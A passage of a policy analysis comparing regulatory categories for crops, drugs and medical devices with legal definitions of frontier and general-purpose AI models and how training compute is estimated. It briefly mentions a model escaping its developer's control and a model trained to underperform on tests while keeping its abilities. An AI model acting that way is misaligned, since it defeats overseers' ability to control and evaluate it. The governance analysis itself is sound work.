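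Canada's rule had its own weakness, the word "novel". Breeders are always trying to produce something new, and they had to decide for themselves whether a plant was novel enough to need a review. *Reducing the regulatory burden of plant biotechnology regulations in Canada* (Lubieniechi, Gleim and Smyth, 2025) reports a 2018 survey of 100 breeders, of whom 34% had ended a line of research because the product would have counted as novel, and 19% had changed their goals to avoid this. One breeder understood that a 10% higher yield might be enough to count as novel. An industry association, CropLife Canada, helped fund the research, and the survey could not measure how much harm the reviews had prevented. Still, it is good evidence that a vague category can deter people whose work would have fallen outside it.

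Under the 2023 guidance, breeders always need authorisation for a plant with foreign DNA or a new, commercially useful herbicide tolerance. For other plants, they must still judge whether the trait could do significant harm. The foreign DNA rule departs from regulating plants only by their traits, because it applies even if the inserted gene does nothing dangerous. But officials can find foreign DNA in the finished plant, which makes this rule much easier to enforce than one about gene editing.

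The EU has since moved some way towards Canada's approach. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates a category for edited plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. According to the European Commission, the regulation applies from July 17, 2028, and the old rules govern these plants until then. A qualifying plant may have insertions or substitutions of up to 20 DNA letters each, or deletions of any length, with at most three such changes in each protein-coding sequence. It may have up to 20 changes in total for each copy of its genome, so a plant with four copies may have up to 80. Separate conditions cover DNA taken from plants it could be crossed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*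 (2026) explains that qualifying plants are exempt from the GMO rules, although growers can't use them in organic farming and sellers must label the seed.

An edited plant stays under the GMO rules, however small the change, if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide. The Cibus canola, if edited, would stay under those rules, while an identical plant made with radiation would remain exempt. The regulation's preamble says that herbicide-tolerant crops can breed resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a reason to regulate the trait in every plant, as Canada does, but the new law applies the trait test only to plants already covered because of how they were made.

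Even countries known for regulating crops by the product have also considered the method used to make it. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the US Department of Agriculture reviewed plants whose developers had inserted DNA with *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that counts as a plant pest. Shooting the same DNA into the plant on tiny particles did not trigger that review. The distinction made jurisdictional sense because the department's legal power concerned plant pests, but officials could not use it to judge which plant was riskier.

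### Drugs: names, structures and effects

The simplest drug laws list the substances they control. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts named substances into five schedules, so once a laboratory identifies a powder, everyone knows whether it is illegal. But a chemist can change a few atoms and sell a drug that isn't on the list. This trade peaked in 2014, when the EU's drug monitoring agency recorded 101 substances it had not seen before, about two a week. Each needed its own assessment before a government could add it to the list.

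With the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, Congress tried to control new drugs before chemists invented them. The Act treats a substance intended for human consumption like a drug in the strictest schedule if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the top two schedules. Most courts also require a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or evidence that the defendant claimed or intended one. This second requirement protects people who sell harmless chemicals that resemble drugs only in structure.

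But chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. Two molecules may share a skeleton and differ in one group of atoms, and whether that difference matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Pheneticists faced the same difficulty, but under the Act the answer can decide whether someone goes to prison. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET after experts disagreed about its similarity to a listed drug. The judge found the Act too vague as applied to AET. Other courts have mostly upheld the Act, but prosecutors have to prove similarity again in each case. Since *McFadden v. United States* (2015), they must also show that the defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue.

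The United States now defines a whole class of drugs by their structural relation to fentanyl, an opioid that is lethal in tiny doses. The definition lists which parts of the fentanyl molecule can be replaced, and with what, for the result to remain in the class. A laboratory can therefore decide from the structure alone whether a substance belongs, without debating how similar it is to fentanyl. The Drug Enforcement Administration introduced the class as a temporary measure in 2018, and Congress made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that police encounters with new fentanyl variants had fallen by about 90% in the two years after the temporary order.

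The class covers thousands of possible molecules, most of which nobody has made. When government scientists tested some of them, they found a few with little or no opioid effect and at least one that seemed to block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. The Biden administration had proposed a quick procedure for removing harmless molecules from the class, but the 2025 Act does not include it. The class also leaves out nitazenes, another family of very strong opioids with a different chemical skeleton, which dealers began selling more widely after the fentanyl order. A structural class is a good way to stop small variations on a known drug, but it does not cover drugs with unrelated structures.

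The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of any substance, whatever its chemical structure, that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines because the definition would otherwise have covered products such as tea. Drugs already listed under the older law remain under that law.

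The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had largely ended open sale of the substances it covered, and more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling them. Use of these substances among 16- to 24-year-olds in England and Wales fell from 2.6% to 1.2% in a year. But street dealers took over part of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The review could not separate the Act's effect from other changes at the time. The Act's clearest success was against shops, which had depended on being able to say their products were legal.

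Proving an effect in court was harder. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had warned in 2015 that only human experience can establish for certain that a substance is psychoactive, and nobody runs clinical trials on newly seized substances. Prosecutors instead rely on laboratory tests that show whether a substance acts on the relevant receptors in cells, together with published research and expert testimony. Whether the Act covered "poppers", which people inhale for a brief high, depended on its wording. The Council advised in 2016 that poppers act on blood vessels outside the brain and so affect the mind only indirectly, and the government accepted that they fell outside the Act.

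Nobody doubted the effect of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, but in 2017 two trials collapsed over the argument that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument later that year. In 2023 the government still added nitrous oxide to the list of controlled drugs, mainly because it wanted to punish possession, which the 2016 Act generally does not. The UK thus went back to a named list when it wanted stricter rules and already knew which substance it was worried about.

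### Medical devices: resemblance to an earlier product

US law has a more unusual test for medical devices. A company normally has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the company can instead use a route called 510(k), after a section of the statute, and show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

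A predicate may itself have reached the market by this route, and so may its own predicate, back to devices that companies sold before the law took effect in 1976. FDA never required companies to prove that most of those devices were safe. Each device in the chain is linked to its predicate by resemblance and need not have been developed from it, so a company can cite a competitor's product that it had no part in designing.

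Each device in a series can closely resemble the one before it even though the last differs greatly from the first. Suppose each new version of an implant is 5% thinner than its predicate, and a reviewer reasonably accepts 5% as a minor change. After 14 versions, the implant is less than half as thick as the original, and no reviewer has compared the two. Real devices change in many respects at once. Companies can also cite several predicates for a single device, which lets them combine features that nobody has tested together.

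*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced such a chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket. FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. The chain ran through 95 devices over more than five decades, back to metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had since abandoned because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after British registry data showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight within five years. Metal particles from the joint were damaging the surrounding tissue.

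DePuy also made a resurfacing version, which used the same socket but needed full approval, so FDA examined evidence about the device itself and declined to approve it. The agency therefore had the expertise to spot a problem, but in the 510(k) review it had assessed whether the other version was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

In 2011 *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, an Institute of Medicine review of the 510(k) route requested by FDA, reached a similar conclusion. It found that 510(k) could not reliably screen for safety and effectiveness, because the law directs reviewers to compare new devices with older ones, and most of the original devices had not been assessed. It recommended replacing the route instead of repairing it, but added that the committee had not found 510(k) devices to be generally unsafe. FDA kept the route.

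There is a good case for keeping the 510(k) pathway. Most new devices are small improvements on old ones, and a full trial for every new catheter would cost a great deal and delay better products. FDA can demand clinical data in a 510(k) review when it sees a reason to. Ralph Hall, a law professor with ties to the device industry, examined submissions from 2005 to 2009 and found that over 99.5% had not led to a recall of the most serious kind. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of the 113 such recalls in the same years, or 71%, involved devices cleared through 510(k). Both figures can be right, since far more devices use 510(k) than full approval. Neither counts the harm from devices that fail slowly and have not yet been recalled, which was true of the ASR for several years.

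FDA has since tightened the route. In 2014 it told companies they could not take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal hips. It has also encouraged companies to choose more recent predicates, which may meet modern standards but are further along the chain of predicates.

AI devices are also cleared through chains of predicates. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) examined devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third cited a predicate that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain, so software for one task could help clear software for another. The study found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring,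 but a program that misses slightly more tumours than it should may never be recalled.

### When each basis works

A method is a workable basis for a category when officials can check which method a developer used. They can check a crop for foreign DNA, but a one-letter edit doesn't show how it was made. Where the product keeps no trace of the method, the law needs reliable records from the time of development and someone with the power to inspect them. The method also has to predict harm better than the alternatives. It may do so when a technology is new and nobody knows which traits to fear, which is the best argument for the EU's original choice. That argument weakens as evidence about individual products accumulates.

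Legal categories based on traits or effects work better when lawmakers can name the trait or effect that worries them. A breeder can test whether a plant tolerates a particular herbicide, but whether it is "novel" is harder to test. The burden of proof also matters. A British prosecutor must convince a jury that a powder affects the mind, while a Canadian breeder who wants approval must supply the data. An uncertain test of effects is therefore much less of a problem in a licensing scheme than in a criminal trial.

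A rule based on resemblance can spare a developer from repeating tests on a product that has barely changed. The rule needs a reference product that someone has tested, a limit on the total change from that reference as well as on each step, and a way to remove a bad reference. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had a serious recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. A regulator that knows a product's predecessors can use their record to decide whether to examine it more closely, even if descent alone should not be enough to clear it.

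## Which definitions of frontier and general-purpose models are in force?

As of December 2026, most laws that single out powerful AI models identify them by training compute. Compute describes how a developer made the model, so these laws resemble the EU's original approach to crops more than Canada's. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU uses lower thresholds and lets officials include models below them or exclude models above them. China sets no compute threshold and classifies the services that companies offer to the public.

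| Jurisdiction and category | Basis | Number | Exceptions and additions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | Generality, indicated by compute and type of output | 10^23 FLOP, in guidance only | Narrow models above the line are out; general models below it are in | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, presumed from compute | 10^25 FLOP | Provider can rebut the presumption; Commission can designate other models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
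| California (SB 53): frontier model | Compute, for foundation models only | 10^26 operations | No exceptions; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act): frontier model | As in California | 10^26 operations | As in California since the March 2026 amendments | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315): frontier model | As in California | 10^26 operations | Follows California's definition | Enacted in 2026 |
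| US federal (Executive Order 14110) | Dangerous capabilities, with compute as an interim test for reporting | 10^26 operations | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| US federal (FRONTIER Act): frontier model | Compute | 10^26 operations | Officials could change the number | Bill introduced July 2026 |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act): high-compute AI system | Compute, plus criteria on technology and risk | 10^26 FLOP | System must meet the further criteria too | In force since January 2026 |
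| China: generative AI service | Type of service offered to the public | None | Excludes services not offered to the public | In force since August 2023 |

### General-purpose models in the EU

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many kinds of product. The article gives large-scale self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, as a typical case but does not require it. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

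Each of these conditions requires judgement about how many tasks count as many or how well a model must do them. The European Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks, so its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

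The compute figure comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Training such a model typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission put language first among the output types because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

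The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick in *EU Commission* (2025). Its reference examples then included several models below 10^23, but the Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It raised the threshold to 10^23 because officials had changed their minds about which models were typical, rather than because of any finding that generality takes more compute than they had thought. A pheneticist's groups can similarly change with the list of traits.

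The guidelines give several examples. A model trained on broad internet text with 10^24 FLOP is likely to be general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with the same compute meets the criterion because it produces text, but it falls outside the category if transcription is all it does well. A music generator that sings lyrics is treated the same way. A weather model trained with that much compute doesn't meet the criterion, since it produces neither language nor pictures from text. A model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is good at a wide range of tasks.

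In Schauer's terms, the criterion is a rule of thumb, because officials can look past it to the property they care about. It is also not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so most companies have good reason to treat 10^23 as the threshold.

The guidelines also cover developers that update a model every few weeks. The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Any changes the same provider makes afterwards, before or after release, are part of the same model's life. The provider must therefore keep the documentation up to date, but an update doesn't create a new model. Other rules apply when a different company modifies the model.

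### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 51 creates a stricter category within general-purpose models, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act excuses open-source providers from some paperwork for ordinary general-purpose models, but not for models with systemic risk.

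The article mixes rule and judgement:

- Paragraph 1(a) covers a model with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. This is a standard, because someone must choose the tests and decide which models are the most advanced.
- Paragraph 1(b) lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This is also a standard.
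- Paragraph 2 is a rule. It presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.
- Paragraph 3 tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The duty is firm, but the Commission judges when it arises.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider a list of factors. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the text, lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Later factors concern what the model can do and how many people use it. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that run AI agents. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least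 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training is finished. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. The provider can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, doesn't belong in the category, and support them with benchmark scores or forecasts. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but it can reopen the case if the facts change.

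The Commission will not accept the argument that a highly capable model is safe because the company has added safeguards. This seems right, since the duties in this category consist largely of adding safeguards. Otherwise, a company could add safeguards to leave the category and then be free to drop them.

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP owes the extra duties from that point, even if it fails to notify anyone, while the provider of a designated model owes them only once the Commission informs it of the designation. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider of a designated model ask for reassessment after six months if it has detailed new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category. Schauer's worry that officials find it easier to grant exemptions from a rule than to extend it applies less here, because the Act expressly gives the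 Commission both powers.

The level of capability that counts as "high-impact" also changes over time, because the Commission assesses a rebuttal by comparing the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model notified in 2027 may therefore fall outside the category even if it is identical to one that the category covered in 2025, which is the usual drawback of categories that depend on rank. The Commission could still designate the later model because of its reach.

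The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, dated July 27, shows no amendment to these tests. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, and that the Commission had not committed to moving it despite requests from experts and EU governments.

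Companies now face consequences for getting the classification wrong. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

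### California's definition, clause by clause

California's definition of a frontier model builds on its definition of a foundation model. Under section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Each condition is a matter of judgement. The EU's conditions differ slightly because they refer to the generality a model displays rather than what its developer designed it for. A model that unexpectedly became good at many things would therefore fit the EU's wording more easily.

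Under the rule, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". These are two formats in which computers handle numbers, so a developer can't avoid the category by switching formats. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other "material modifications" by the developer. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would enter the category during the second stage. The only part of the count open to argument is which modifications are "material".

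A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, including someone who has not yet used 10^26 operations but intends to. A "large frontier developer" also meets the revenue threshold of $500 million, which an earlier version of the bill set at $100 million.

Unlike in the EU, a developer in California cannot exempt its model by arguing that it is harmless, and no official can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Legislators dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations will take effect only if the Legislature amends the statute.

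The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or the model escaping its developer's control. This definition determines what companies must assess and report, but not which models count as frontier models. A model that could never cause such harm is still a frontier model if its training used enough compute.

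SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it does not specify how much change is substantial. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. Two companies could therefore make similar updates and reach different conclusions, though outsiders can at least compare their criteria.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a "frontier model" mainly as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's wording, removing both the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models.

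The amendment brought some models into the category and removed others. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, and another spends $10 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one with 10^24 operations. The original act covered only the distilled model, while the amended act covers only the first company's model, although New York still uses the same name for the category.

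New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, confirms that Illinois has also enacted its law, SB 315. The Illinois law defines frontier models as California's does but imposes heavier duties. It requires outside evaluation, while California only requires companies to disclose whether they used it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the evaluations prove expensive, they will be a good test of whether a definition written for disclosure also suits a heavier duty.

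### The federal origin of 10^26

All three states took their reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, directly or indirectly, from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which the states left out. A model trained mainly to design proteins can therefore need a thousand times more compute to reach California's threshold than to reach the order's, and it may not count as a foundation model.

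No released model crossed the 10^26 threshold while Biden's order was in force. The first to do so, by the Center for Data Innovation's account, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order on January 20. The figure has lasted much longer in state law than in the order. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes definitions in statutes from those in agency regulations or executive orders. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but a state legislature has to pass another act to remove a number from a statute.

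The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June 2026, would put a threshold of 10^26 operations into federal law. That same week, OpenAI published a plan for Congress to adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to two House committees.

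According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the FRONTIER Act uses the same training compute threshold as California but would let federal officials change it by rule. It would also divide developers into tiers by size and require the largest to hire licensed outside auditors. If officials raised the threshold to 10^27 operations and Congress had not preempted the state laws, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model in Illinois but not under federal law.

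The federal government has also acted on particular models without defining a category for them. According to CSIS, an export control directive issued in June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Like listing a drug by name, this approach is quick and precise, but it does not cover a similar model that another company trains later.

A legal category can stay the same when its label changes. If a president told federal agencies to call all AI "superintelligence", a word that ordinarily means AI far more capable than people, but left the legal definition alone, no company's duties would change. The term would simply apply to everything the definition covers, even a spam filter. New York did the opposite in March, when it kept the name "frontier model" but changed which models it covered. A company has to read the definition to work out its duties,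 since it may learn very little from the name.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires operators to assess and reduce risks, and to prepare for safety incidents, if their AI system's training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. This compute threshold is a rule, but the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria about how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. A system must meet these criteria too, so the category is narrower and applying it requires judgement. The Act has a separate category, "high-impact AI", for systems used in sensitive areas such as health care.

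China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 15, 2023. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. This test is close to a rule, since one can usually tell whether a service is open to the public. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a phrase that leaves officials much discretion. Separate Chinese measures apply to recommendation algorithms and to "deep synthesis", which includes face-swapping and voice imitation.

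China's 2023 measures apply according to whether a model is offered to the public, rather than how much compute was used to train it. A small company with a public chatbot can fall under them even if its model used a thousandth of California's compute threshold, while a company that trains an enormous model and uses it only in its own laboratory falls outside them.

### The same model under different laws

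CSIS compared nine frameworks, including voluntary ones, and found that they largely agree on what developers should do but differ on which models and harms to cover. Five hypothetical models show how strongly coverage depends on the definition. Here, "California" also refers to Illinois and, from January, to New York.

| Model | EU: general-purpose? | EU: systemic risk? | California: frontier? |
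|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Presumed | No |
| Chatbot model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Presumed | Yes |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Probably not |
| Efficient language model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as capable as the best | Yes | Yes, by its capabilities | No |
| Language model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, used only for in-house research | No | No | Yes |

None of these laws covers the weather model, because each requires generality as well as compute. The efficient model meets the EU's capability standard, but its provider has no duty to notify anyone, because for now only a compute threshold triggers that duty. In practice, the Commission would have to discover how capable the model is and designate it.

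CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models than any US state law, and the first and fourth rows support this, but the last row is an exception. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market, although a provider that plans to sell one may have to notify the Commission during training. California's definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company uses the model, and a large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use.

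## Why do laws use training compute, and how is it counted?

Lawmakers use training compute mainly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and because it gives some indication of what the model will be able to do. Boyd's theory of kinds would support a compute threshold if large training runs reliably produced many abilities together. Good evidence supports part of that claim.

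### From compute to risk

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that describe how loss falls as training compute rises. In a typical scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−b, where C is the compute and b is a small positive number. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut that part by about 11%, whether from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. Powers of ten are therefore a natural scale for thresholds. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data.

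*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally had lower loss. Laws don't regulate loss itself, but abilities usually improve as loss falls, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, early versions of which could hardly do arithmetic until accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

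Some researchers think such jumps come from how we score answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 0.1% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new ability. This explanation doesn't help a regulator much, since a cyberattack that nearly works is still harmless.

Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single task, as Erben and colleagues note. It therefore suits a law about generally capable models better than a law about one dangerous skill.

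The last step, from ability to risk, also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an early and influential defence of such thresholds, calls compute a very crude proxy for risk because each of the three steps is imperfect. If the correlation at each step were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and compute affected risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

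### Why lawmakers accept a crude proxy

Compute has practical advantages that better proxies lack. Companies plan large training runs in advance, and Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main run begins, developers can be reasonably sure that it will cross a threshold. That is early enough to require them to protect the model from theft during training, a duty that would be useless if it began only after testing.

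Compute is also a single number, so two companies can compare their models without agreeing on which tests matter. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping most of its abilities, but with a given training method, halving the compute makes the model less capable. Better training methods weaken this argument over time, as does using more compute when the model answers questions.

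Compute thresholds also spare most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and experiments and assuming cheap chip rental. They also cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million in 2026 and $18 million in 2028, so a fixed threshold would protect small developers less each year.

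Outsiders can check a model's training compute, at least roughly, without seeing the model itself. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill customers for that use. These records don't reveal the training data or the model's design, which developers guard more closely.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should only be a first filter, as do *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and the later California Report. Evaluations would then determine what safeguards each model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration, which doesn't by itself prove that the site is dangerous, before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

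Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duty should be. Compute alone can trigger notification and testing, along with a few precautions if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. The two also stress that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, since a small hiring model can discriminate as easily as a large one.

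The EU comes fairly close to this design because a provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. California doesn't let developers rebut their classification, which is easier to defend while its law mostly requires disclosure.

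A threshold that catches too many models is much easier to defend as a filter than one that catches too few, because closer scrutiny can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody scrutinizes a dangerous model below it. This is another reason to set the threshold low, but a regulator also has to be able to examine the models it catches. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that it would cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the Commission could hardly have used them to plan its staffing.

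### Two ways to count

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

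6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

These are close to the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The result is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about a third of California's threshold. Erben and colleagues use a slightly higher token count for this model and get 3.8 × 10^25. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each text. When they included it, the total was 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula was only about 6% too low.

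The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, typically 20% to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If they ran for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the answer from the formula. The total would be 2.0 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation and 5.9 × 10^25 at 60%, so an estimate based only on the chips and the dates can be far off.

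Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8 × 10^25 and the other gives 1.4 times as much, the estimates fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would be 9.5 × 10^25 in this example.

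The European Commission (2025) lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A provider could therefore estimate 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that actually used 1.1 × 10^25, and not notify anyone.

A finished model, like a gene-edited plant, doesn't carry a reliable record of how its developer made it, so regulators need other evidence. If a provider's two estimates of training compute differ by a factor of ten, at least one is wrong, but a dishonest provider could adjust both. Cloud companies' records are harder to fake, but some developers own their data centres, and others could split a training run between several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are also outside Europe, where EU officials would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting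 whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although the developer of such a model may have found a more efficient way to train it.

### What goes into the count

Neither formula specifies which computing to count. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities.

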